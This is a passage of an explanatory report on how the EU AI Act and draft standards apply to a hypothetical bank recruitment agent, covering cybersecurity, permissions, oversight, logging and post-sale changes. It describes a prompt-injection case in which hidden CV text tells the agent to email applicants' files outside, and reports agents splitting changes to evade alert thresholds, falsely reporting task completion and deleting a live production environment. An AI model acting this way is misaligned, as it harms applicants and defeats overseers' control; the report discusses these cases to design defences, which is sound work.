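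Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists five threats that technical solutions must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list omits prompt injection, which Gardhouse and Oueslati consider a gap. The general duty still covers prompt injection, because a manipulated CV, for example, is an attempt to alter the agent's output.

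The enquiry draft of May 2026, published in part by iTeh Standards, defines direct and indirect prompt injection. It gives each of the five listed threats separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. A single clause of about a page covers threats to generative AI, and no heading mentions agents or permissions. Agent providers would therefore get the most detail on attacks that are not their main problem.

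### Permissions outside the model

Suppose the hidden text in the CV contains an instruction to email every applicant's file to an outside address. The provider could add a rule against this to the agent's instructions, but the model would still have to interpret that rule as text, and an attacker might word the hidden text so that the model ignores the rule.

A safer design withholds the email account's password from the model. The model can only propose an action, by sending a function call to an ordinary program. The program carries out the action only if it is on a fixed list of what the agent may do for this vacancy. The program never interprets the CV, so hidden text in it cannot change which actions the program allows.

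According to Nannini and colleagues, the January 2026 draft of prEN 18282 gave the example of an email agent that should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The draft also flagged the risk of agents that can run any code they write. JTC 21 may have changed both passages before the enquiry. Nannini and colleagues infer from the Act that a standard on Article 15 must in any case address permissions for systems that use tools.

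By the same reasoning, the recruitment agent should be able to read the CVs for its current vacancy, see free times in the recruiters' calendars, make bookings and save draft emails. It does not need the bank's personnel records or permission to send email. Without them, the attack on the applicants' files would fail even if the hidden text completely misled the model.

Permissions also limit damage when there is no attacker. In December 2025, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage in one region of the company's cloud service. A program that blocked deletions in live systems would have stopped such an action, whatever caused the model to attempt it.

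But permissions cannot prevent misuse of an action the agent needs. Ranking CVs is the agent's job, so the program would let a manipulated ranking through. To reduce this risk, the provider could have one component copy facts such as qualifications into fixed fields and let the ranking component see only those fields. An applicant could also use the chat to try to get the agent to reveal other people's answers, so the program should give each chat access to only that applicant's file.

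### What the provider would have to show on cybersecurity

Under the May 2026 draft, the provider would document the agent's circumstances and vulnerabilities, the threats and risks, and the provider's own measures and tests. The tests include adversarial testing, with stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as a real adversary would. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider could use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

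The provider cannot use the 3,000-run calculation for attacks, because attackers choose the input most likely to work and try again when it fails. An agent that resisted 3,000 ordinary attacks might still fail against a new one. Evidence that the agent lacks permission to do serious damage is more useful than a low attack success rate in tests.

The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so other standards would have to cover an attacker who stole a recruiter's password. Its definition of cybersecurity risk is also weak, because a note links that risk to "harm to an organization". If someone manipulated the ranking without damaging the bank, honest applicants would still lose out. The draft's introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights, and JTC 21 should add it to the definition.

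Another European standard, EN 304 223 from the telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks of AI, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The provider can use the standard as evidence of good practice, but the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

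Article 42(3) of the AI Act lets compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. A provider relying on it must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements for both the product and the handling of vulnerabilities, and must demonstrate in the declaration of conformity the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of this second condition, the provider still has to deal with prompt injection.

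This route does not help with accuracy or robustness, and it is open only to products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers. The law applies to products with digital elements, such as software that the bank installs, and to remote processing that supports them. If the bank used the recruitment agent only through a website, the agent might fall outside the law, and its provider would have to show compliance with Article 15 directly. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for the agent.

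CEN and CENELEC published the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first sets general principles for all products, and others will cover particular products, including browsers.

Browsers with AI agents may have no harmonised standard to follow under the Cyber Resilience Act. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that ETSI's drafters had explicitly excluded them from EN 304 617, the draft standard for browsers. Such browsers must still meet the Act's requirements. Their makers would also need an outside assessment, because the Act lets browser makers assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent.

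Excluding agents is understandable, because a browser that acts on what it reads has different security problems from one that only displays it. But it leaves the riskier kind of browser without a standard. This would also affect the recruitment agent's provider if the agent worked as part of a browser to search networking sites.

### Whether general requirements are enough

The Future Society concluded in an earlier report that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In May 2026 Gardhouse and Oueslati called on the Commission to ensure that JTC 21 addresses agents explicitly. They want it to prioritise human oversight, data that agents collect continuously, and accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks.

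Nannini and colleagues defend the general approach, arguing that legislators deliberately regulated AI systems instead of particular designs so that the law would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. A standard on Article 9 has to address autonomy whether or not it uses the word "agent", and one on Article 15 has to address attacks through tools. They add that the drafters have recognised that agents pose particular difficulties.

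StandICT.eu lists Enrico Panai, who co-wrote the paper, among the experts involved in the accuracy standard. He and his co-authors know the drafts well and have a reason to think well of the work, but the paper still finds that the standards address the problems of agents only in part. It also finds that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the January cybersecurity draft.

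The defence is convincing about the law, because every problem described here, from compounding errors to hidden instructions, falls under Article 9 or Article 15 as written. It is less convincing about the standards, which are meant to turn general duties into methods that an engineer can apply. A provider that already knows it must limit an agent's permissions gains little from a standard that only confirms this. JTC 21 could respond to the enquiry comments by keeping its requirements general and adding test methods for agents, such as how to measure accuracy over a whole task or which permissions to check. This would not require a new standard.

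### When agents meet other agents

An applicant may use an agent too. It could write the CV, answer the recruitment agent's questions and negotiate a time for the interview. The bank and the recruitment company would know little about how the applicant's agent worked, and the applicant might not know much more.

In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, from conflict between agents with competing goals and from collusion at other people's expense. Two booking agents that kept moving the same interview would be miscoordinating. A more serious case would be a recruitment agent that favoured CVs written by its own underlying model, which would put applicants who wrote their own at a disadvantage without any agent malfunctioning.

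The evidence for such risks is indirect. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when either worked alone. The experiment studied an adversary who deliberately combined the models, so it does not show how often agents cause harm when they interact without one. The 2010 stock market flash crash is a closer example of such interaction. Automated trading systems reacted to each other and briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion in value, although none had malfunctioned.

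The AI Act covers interactions between AI systems. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse resulting from interaction with "other AI systems", and the May 2026 risk management draft repeats this definition. Article 72 requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other systems after the sale. But each provider has these duties only for its own system. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked components with a common high-risk purpose as one system, but Nugteren points out that this does not help when separate companies control agents with different purposes.

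Because no provider can test its agent against every other agent, Nugteren suggests testing types of situation, such as conflicting instructions, competitive pressure and encounters with systems that have other objectives. The recruitment company could build a few applicant agents, some honest and some manipulative, and check whether the ranking changes when these agents replace human applicants with the same qualifications. Nugteren would give the main responsibility for such tests to system providers and deployers, who know where the agent will work, and would have model suppliers document any interactions they have tested. Nugteren also wants harmonised standards to include methods for these tests, but only after practical trials.

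If something goes wrong between agents, the cause is hard to find. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. They had the complete logs, whereas a recruitment company investigating a rejected application would normally have only its own agent's half of the conversation.

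## Human oversight, logging and transparency for agents

If the recruitment agent treats an applicant unfairly, someone at the bank has to notice, correct the mistake and find out how it happened. The AI Act's articles on logging (12), transparency (13) and human oversight (14) require the provider to make this possible.

JTC 21 had planned to cover all three articles in a single draft, prEN 18229-1, but has since split it into Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists all three parts as under development. Part 3 is the newest, and its comment period in Germany ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to human oversight for use until the standards are ready, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

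### What the recruiter must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
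- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the agent, such as a screen that shows why it ranked one applicant above another. The provider can also specify measures for the bank to carry out, such as a weekly review of rejected CVs. The measures must match the agent's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A bank that uses the agent for 5,000 trainee scheme applications therefore needs stronger oversight than one that uses it for a single vacancy with twelve applicants.

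*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on enforcing oversight duties, points out that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. Under Article 26, the bank must assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reinstate an applicant has little power to override the system, even with an override button.

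*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Software can help with the first two, but the last two depend more on the employer. If the bank pays recruiters a bonus for filling vacancies quickly, they have a reason to accept the agent's shortlist without much checking.

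### Approval, live monitoring and later review

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards. Approval gives the most control over a single action but takes the most time. Live monitoring lets the agent work without waiting, but helps only if the person can react before harm occurs. Later review takes the least effort and can reveal patterns across many decisions, but it comes too late if the action is irreversible.

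Nannini and colleagues conclude that later review is insufficient if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The agent then needs controls such as a confirmation prompt before the action. By that test, the provider could divide the recruitment agent's work as follows:

| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a CV | Later review | Reading changes nothing, and the log shows which files the agent opened |
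| Ranking applicants | Later review, before any rejections go out | The bank can still change the order, and unfair patterns are visible only across many CVs |
| Sending a rejection | Approval | The bank cannot unsend the email, and the applicant may accept another job |
| Changing an applicant's record | Live monitoring | The bank can restore one record easily, but a fault could spread to hundreds |

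The assignment depends on the bank's systems. If its database keeps no earlier versions, changing a record is irreversible and needs approval too. Deleting a record should need approval either way.

The agent's speed also limits how much harm an employee can prevent. Suppose the agent changes one record per second and an employee takes 30 seconds to notice a fault and stop it. By then it has changed 30 records, which the bank can restore. If the agent sent emails at the same speed, 30 people would already have received the wrong message. The provider could instead have a program pause the agent when it makes an unusual number of changes and let the employee decide whether it may continue.

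According to the table of contents published by DIN, the August 2026 draft of Part 3 has clauses on later review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Others cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. These are the right subjects for agents, but no heading mentions agents or approval before an action.

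An agent can keep working while one of its actions awaits human approval. Nannini and colleagues suggest holding only the actions that depend on the pending one. For example, while a candidate's rejection awaits the recruiter's approval, the agent could continue screening CVs for another vacancy. But if the recruiter has paused the ranking because it looks unfair, the agent should not use it to book interviews.

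Instructions to the model cannot guarantee any of this. According to Nannini and colleagues, a language model may have learned to evade oversight from examples in its training data, or because training rewarded it for results it could reach more easily without supervision. Such an agent might split one large change into several small ones to stay below the threshold for an alert. The threshold and the approval step should therefore be in software that the model cannot change, like its permissions.

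### When approval becomes routine

Suppose 400 people apply and the bank interviews ten. A recruiter who spends one minute checking each of the 390 draft rejections needs six and a half hours. At ten seconds each, the checks take 65 minutes, but ten seconds is too short to read a CV. If 2% of the rejections are wrong, the recruiter sees about 49 correct drafts for every mistake and soon learns that clicking "approve" is nearly always right.

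Requiring approval for harmless actions makes this worse. A recruiter who also has to confirm every CV the agent opens and every calendar it checks will pay less attention when the agent proposes rejecting a candidate. The provider should require approval only for the few actions that justify it.

Research gives little reason to assume that people will catch the agent's mistakes. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) reports that empirical studies suggest people are unreliable overseers, because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, also considers people poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). These general findings do not show how many errors a recruiter would miss with this agent, so the provider would have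 to measure that itself.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An assessor could use a checklist to confirm that the agent has an override button and that the bank has trained its staff. Only an experiment would show whether recruiters use the button when they should.

For example, the provider could plant unjustified rejections among ordinary ones and count how many the recruiters catch. Catching 60 out of 100 would give an estimated detection rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points if the results were independent. At that rate, with eight wrong rejections among 390, the bank would still send about three.

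A realistic test is expensive because errors must be rare. If only 2% of the drafts contain a planted error, the provider needs 5,000 drafts to include 100 errors. Planting errors more often would save money, but frequent errors keep people alert, so the result would probably be too optimistic. The provider should also count how often recruiters overturn correct decisions, since a recruiter who rejected every draft would catch all the errors.

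The draft of Part 3 includes a clause on testing for automation bias. If the final standard requires an experiment with real users, the results will give authorities much better evidence than a training certificate would. If a checklist is enough, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity for oversight that doesn't work.

Fink thinks a more suitable role for people is to hear out those affected by a decision. The bank could let rejected applicants ask a recruiter to reconsider, and the recruiter would read one CV carefully with a specific complaint in mind. This would catch some errors that routine approval misses, but it would not help applicants who never suspect a mistake.

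### Whether an agent has a safe state

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that Article 14 treats stopping an agent as straightforward, even though the agent may have no safe state to return to because it can place orders or make payments that nobody can reverse. They also argue that the article relies too much on human attention, when control over a fast agent depends on technical tools such as anomaly detection and automatic logs.

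Article 14 lists the stop function as one of several abilities that the provider must enable as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and it requires the oversight measures as a whole to match the agent's risk and autonomy. If stopping the agent would come too late, the provider can require approval before the action or remove the agent's ability to take it. Article 12 also requires the automatic logs that Gardhouse and Oueslati want, so the Act does not rely only on human attention.

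For the recruitment agent, the provider could define a safe state in advance. After a stop, the agent would start no new actions, and a separate program would cancel its scheduled tasks and hold unsent drafts. The program would also list any half-finished work, such as an interview in the recruiter's calendar that the applicant has not confirmed, so that a person could complete or cancel it. This would prevent further harm, but it would not recall emails already sent.

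The objection is stronger for agents whose work depends on fast, irreversible actions, such as trading. Waiting for human approval would make such an agent too slow to be useful, and stopping it partway might leave its user with a half-completed transaction. If the agent is high-risk, proportionality does not exempt its provider from Article 9. The provider must still be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and if it cannot, it should not sell the agent for that purpose.

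### Who takes the blame

Suppose a bank rejects a job applicant because its AI agent misread her career break as unemployment. A recruiter approved the rejection, so the bank might blame the recruiter, even though the recruiter had ten seconds to decide and could not see how the agent had interpreted the CV.

Nannini and colleagues report that Fink, in her analysis of Article 14, warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. She is mainly concerned about public authorities, where officials may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the knowledge to influence. According to Leiden University, she calls this setting the human up for failure. She also warns against using a human overseer as a reason to weaken other safeguards.

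The same can happen in a private company. A provider that finds unequal rejection rates in its tests could improve the model, or it could tell recruiters in the instructions to check every ranking for bias. The instruction is cheaper, but it leaves the problem to recruiters who see too few cases to solve it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* offers a way to test whether the blame is fair. It argues that the first three of its conditions (power, access to the facts and self-control) are together enough for moral responsibility. A recruiter who lacked one of them was a poor safeguard and, in most cases, is also the wrong person to blame. The AI Act is consistent with this view, since it places its duties on the provider and the bank as organisations, but it does not stop the bank from disciplining the recruiter.

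The draft of Part 3 has a clause that limits how much risk providers can leave to the deployer's measures. A strict limit could prevent providers from relying on recruiters instead of improving the product.

### Reconstructing a rejection

If the applicant complains, an investigator needs more than the final ranking. The log should connect the recruiter's instruction to each action that followed, including those in other companies' software. For applicant 172, it might contain these entries:

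| Entry | Time | Source | Event | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | Recruiter | Starts the search with version 3 of the hiring criteria | – |
| 2 | 09:02:40 | Permission program | Allows the agent to read CV 172 | 1 |
| 3 | 09:02:43 | Agent | Gives the CV 41 points out of 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 09:31:05 | Agent | Ranks the applicant 212th of 400 | 3 and the other scores |
| 5 | 09:31:20 | Agent | Saves a draft rejection | 4 |
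| 6 | 14:10:02 | Recruiter | Opens the draft | 5 |
| 7 | 14:10:05 | Recruiter | Approves and sends it | 6 |

The investigator can see that the recruiter approved the rejection after three seconds without opening the CV. That is evidence of poor oversight, though the rest of the log might show that the recruiter had hundreds of drafts to approve that afternoon. The last column matters because the agent may handle many applicants at once, and the clocks in the bank's database and an outside calendar service may differ.

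The log does not show why the CV received 41 points. The agent can write an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what determined the score. A better record would include the CV as the agent received it, the instructions and the model version. An investigator could then run the CV several times with the career break and several times without it, and compare the scores.

The log should also record what the tools did, not just what the agent reported. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system contradicted their reports. The calendar service's confirmation is therefore better evidence of a booking than the agent's message.

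### What the draft logging standards add

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not prescribe what a log entry for a recruitment agent must contain.

JTC 21 and the international committee SC 42 are supplying the details in two draft standards. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. In spring 2026, the international draft reached its final stage and the European one went to public enquiry. iTeh Standards lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave about six months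 for citation before the requirements apply to the recruitment agent.

The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 suggests that each log entry include the time, source, event type, data and severity level. It covers decisions that one AI system hands to another and cases where a user overrides the system. Logs must make connections between events traceable, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider whose agent works across several tools would find it hard to argue that tracing these connections is unnecessary.

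According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft also requires the log to record how the system handled errors, for example through retries, fallbacks or escalation to a person. If the agent failed to book an interview three times and then moved on to the next applicant, the log should show that.

The European draft of May 2026, in the sample from iTeh Standards, counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so the log could record that the recruiter never opened the CV. If a harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This could mean storing them for much longer than the AI Act's general minimum of six months, because unfair treatment in hiring may become visible only after several recruitment rounds. But the logs contain applicants'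 personal data, so the bank also needs a good reason under data protection law to keep them that long.

The draft defines traceability more narrowly than an applicant might want. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, but an agent could meet both conditions and still have rejected someone for a bad reason. Other clauses cover events that help explain risks to fundamental rights, and the final standard should make clear that these events include the steps behind a decision about an individual.

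The European draft and the risk management draft, prEN 18228, contain normative references to each other, so a provider cannot fully apply either one alone. These references are circular, although the Commission had told the drafters to avoid even chains of references.

### Who must know that an AI is acting

Article 13 requires the provider to give the bank, as the user of the agent, instructions that explain what the agent is for, how accurate it is, when it is likely to fail, and how to oversee it and read its logs. Buyers of agents often get less today. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products, in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations.

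Applicants need different information. Article 50, which already applies, covers part of it. The provider must design the agent so that people who interact with it directly learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The agent therefore has to identify itself as an AI at the start of a chat with an applicant. It should do the same when it emails an applicant to arrange an interview, even though the applicant never chose to use it.

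It is less clear whether the applicant must be told about the agent when it drafts a rejection and the recruiter sends it. Nannini and colleagues read the transparency duties as extending to everyone whose rights or interests an agent's actions affect. That is probably too broad for the rule on direct interaction, because the applicant is corresponding with the recruiter, not with the agent. The provider may have to mark the generated text in a machine-readable way, but that mark is meant for software and does not inform the applicant.

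Article 26 fills most of this gap. A deployer that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. The bank therefore has to inform every applicant, including those who never chat with the agent, and could do so on the application form.

The people whose online profiles the agent found and passed over are harder to reach. The bank arguably used the agent to make a decision about them too, but they never saw the form. Data protection law may separately require the bank to tell them that it collected their data. The provider could make it easier to inform them by having the agent keep a list of the profiles it assessed, with contact addresses where available.

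An applicant may also miss the notice at the start of the chat if they use their own agent to answer the recruitment agent's questions. The bank should repeat the notice in the interview invitation, which the applicant is more likely to read.

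## Agents that change after they are sold

A provider tests its recruitment agent before selling it, but the bank that buys it may use it for years. In that time, the model supplier may release a new version of the model, the provider may add functions, and the agent may store notes on what each recruiter prefers. The provider needs to know which of these changes its original assessment still covers.

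### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the essential requirements or alter the intended purpose. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with its current deployer.

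The provider of the recruitment agent would carry out the new assessment itself, but would not have to redo all of it. CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on EU product law, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

For systems that keep learning after the sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that describes more changes at the start is therefore freer to update later, but it has to assess all of them. It cannot assess a model that does not exist yet, though it could commit to a procedure, such as adopting only new models that pass the original tests at the original thresholds. It is unclear whether planning the procedure counts as planning the change. It should count if the tests are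 demanding, because providers that faced a full reassessment several times a year would be tempted to call every update minor.

The recital behind this rule sets a lower threshold than Article 3(23), which requires that a change actually affect compliance. On the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, and a new operating system is one of the examples. A recital cannot override an article, but a provider that skipped the tests would not know whether its change had affected compliance.

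### When the supplier updates the model

The recruitment company is responsible for the agent after a model update, even if the supplier made the update without asking. The supplier may also withdraw the old version, which would force the company to change versions. The company's contract should therefore fix the model version and guarantee enough notice to test a new one.

To decide whether the update is substantial, the company would run both versions on the same vacancies and compare their errors, their treatment of different groups and their resistance to hidden instructions. Better average accuracy would not be enough to decide this, since a new model can rank disabled applicants less accurately even if it ranks most applicants more accurately.

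CERRE discusses almost the same case without reaching a firm answer. Even an update with a large effect on accuracy might not be substantial if the initial assessment anticipated it. The exemption for learning systems may not apply, because a replacement model has not learned anything from its use in the agent. The company would then have to rely on Article 3(23) and show that it had planned the update.

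Software companies often test an updated version on a small share of users. Doing this with real applicants creates another difficulty, because the AI Act exempts testing before a sale but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems if the provider has a plan, registers the test and obtains informed consent, among other safeguards. If these safeguards are missing, an authority might treat the test as the deployment of a modified system.

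For agents first sold before 2 December 2027, the test is whether the design has changed significantly. The European Union clarified in July 2026 that this test also applies to later units of the same type and model. The legislators did not define a significant change. It cannot be quite the same as a substantial modification, which is a change not planned in the initial conformity assessment, because these older agents may never have had that assessment. Switching to a new AI model might well count as a significant change, which would give providers a reason to keep an outdated one.

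### When the agent gains a tool

If the provider gave the agent a tool for sending rejections without a recruiter's approval, the change would remove a safeguard that the provider's original evidence of human oversight relied on. This would be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment had covered it. Guidance on medical software treats the loss of a user's confirmation step similarly. Connecting a second calendar service with the same permissions would probably not be a substantial modification.

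The best evidence is the agent's list of permissions before and after the change, together with the risk analysis. An authority would want to know whether the tool gives the agent new data, affects new people or allows irreversible actions.

According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that chooses a tool from a documented and tested catalogue is behaving as planned. The law is less clear for agents that accept any tool through a common interface. A provider that advertises this feature has foreseen that customers will add tools, but it cannot have assessed tools that did not yet exist. If a customer, such as a bank, connects a tool that affects compliance, the customer has modified the agent and may become its provider. A list of approved tools would prevent much of this uncertainty.

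### When the agent's memory changes its rankings

The agent might store a note that a recruiter usually rejects applicants who live far from the office, then start ranking such applicants lower. Nobody has changed the model, the tools or the instructions. But if many applicants from one ethnic minority live in distant districts, the agent may now be discriminating indirectly.

The provider is responsible for the design of the memory, while the bank must monitor the agent in use. Each customer's agent will remember different things, so tests on the provider's own copy could miss the problem. The provider could instead have two copies of the bank's agent rank the same applications, one with an empty memory and one with the current memory. A large difference between the two rankings, especially in how groups of applicants compare, would be evidence that the memory has affected compliance.

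It is unclear whether memory counts as learning. Nannini and colleagues use "continuous learning" for changes such as retraining the model on users' data, and treat memory that builds up across sessions as a form of drift. The European Commission page describes learning more broadly, as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which also fits memory. Under that description, the provider could use the exemption by specifying in advance what the agent may remember and how much its memory may affect a ranking. Without those limits, it would be hard to establish the date of the modification.

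Data protection law also favours limited memory. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on agents. According to a summary by Nannini and colleagues, the guidance calls for separate memories for different users and purposes, strict retention periods and a way to erase personal data.

### When the bank rewrites the instructions

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system for screening applicants to entry-level jobs and reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The retailer feeds the system attendance and performance data that the vendor never tested it on, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. If the bank gave its agent a similar new purpose by rewriting the instructions, the bank would take on the provider's duties.

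Smaller changes are harder to classify. The bank might lower the score needed for the shortlist, or use an agent tested on junior jobs for every vacancy. The bank would normally remain a deployer if it used a setting that the provider offered and had tested across its full range. Free-text instructions have no fixed range to test, so if a recruiter asks for candidates who "fit our culture", the provider cannot have tested every interpretation of that phrase.

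An authority would need the history of the bank's instructions, the provider's description of the permitted use, and rankings from before and after the change. It would still lack a clear rule on how far a deployer may extend a purpose within a single listed use. CERRE also finds no rule that directly requires a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. The recruitment company could require this in its contract with the bank.

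### Small changes that add up

Ten updates might each reduce older applicants' chance of being shortlisted by 1%. Each effect could be too small for an ordinary test to detect, but together they would reduce the chance by almost 10% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). The provider should therefore compare every update with the version it originally assessed, as well as with the previous one.

CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for such cumulative effects. It also warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage providers from improving their products. CERRE's series of papers received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. The warning is still reasonable, since a security fix that needed weeks of paperwork would leave users exposed in the meantime.

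An update to one AI system can also harm another that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarms. A planned update by the first system's provider could improve the ratings but make the alarms less reliable. Considered separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

### Whether drifting agents can comply

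In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues argued that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Drift here means that an agent's behaviour moves away from what the provider assessed, for example because it combines its tools in a new way or finds a way around human oversight. The argument has three premises:

1. The provider must be able to show that the agent still behaves within the limits of its conformity assessment.
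2. Some agents move beyond those limits in ways their providers did not anticipate.
3. A provider that cannot trace this movement cannot tell it apart from the agent's normal variation.

The first premise is largely right. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to keep evaluating compliance. But neither requires proof about every run, so good sampling should be enough. The word "currently" was premature because none of the high-risk requirements applies yet, although Nannini and colleagues call them "already binding".

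To support the second premise, they cite Rath's study of multi-agent systems, which found drift in meaning, coordination and behaviour, and found that performance did not decline at a steady rate. They also cite a survey by Kim and colleagues that describes how an attacker can plant a false memory that changes an agent's behaviour only under certain conditions. This is good evidence that drift can happen, but weaker evidence about a single agent with a narrow job. An agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and no lasting memory has little that can drift, although its results could still get worse if applicants started writing their CVs differently.

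The third premise is close to true by definition, so the conclusion covers only agents whose drift really is untraceable. Nannini and colleagues believe that mature methods for evaluating systems of several agents do not exist yet. But they also propose measures that would make much of the drift traceable, including regular snapshots and automatic alerts. A provider of a single agent could answer most of their argument with four measures:

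- Fixed versions: the provider stores the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory together, so that it can restore the agent as it was on a given day.
- Declared limits of change: the technical documentation specifies what may vary and by how much. For example, memory might move an applicant by no more than five places.
- Repeated tests: the provider regularly compares the agent in use with the version it assessed.
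- Thresholds for withdrawal: if results fall too far, the provider stops the agent or restores an earlier version.

The tests have to separate drift from chance. Suppose the agent originally agreed with a panel of recruiters on 90% of shortlisting decisions. Each week the provider tests it on 400 applications, chosen at random from a large pool that the panel has already judged. The standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies by chance, is

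√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

If the provider stopped the agent whenever agreement fell below 87%, it would wrongly stop an unchanged agent about once a year. A threshold of 85.5% would reduce this to about once a decade, but the provider would then take about four months on average to notice a real decline to 88%. The provider could investigate when agreement falls below 87% and stop the agent when it falls below 85.5%.

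These measures would not reveal behaviour that appears only in situations the tests do not cover, so the provider would still need strict permissions to limit the damage.

### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life. Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring* notes that the effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the plan, but in July 2026 the European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template. Both are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements apply to the recruitment agent.

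Much of the data comes from deployers. Rejected applicants complain to the bank, which also knows whom it hired. The provider's contract should therefore require the bank to report figures regularly, such as shortlisting rates by age group and how often recruiters override the agent. If the override rate fell from 8% to 1%, the agent might have improved, or the recruiters might have stopped checking. The provider would have to test which explanation was right.

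According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft of EN 18286 covers monitoring, incident reporting and changes to systems, including predetermined changes to those that keep learning. Companies cannot rely on their existing certificates alone to cover these areas. In a comparison by BSI (2026), ISO 9001 does not cover monitoring under Article 72, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers only the evaluation of the organisation's performance. Neither standard covers serious incident reporting.

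Even a provider that followed EN 18286 carefully could collect data that cannot reveal drift, such as the number of interviews booked.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For the recruitment agent, the most relevant kind is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. The provider must usually report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

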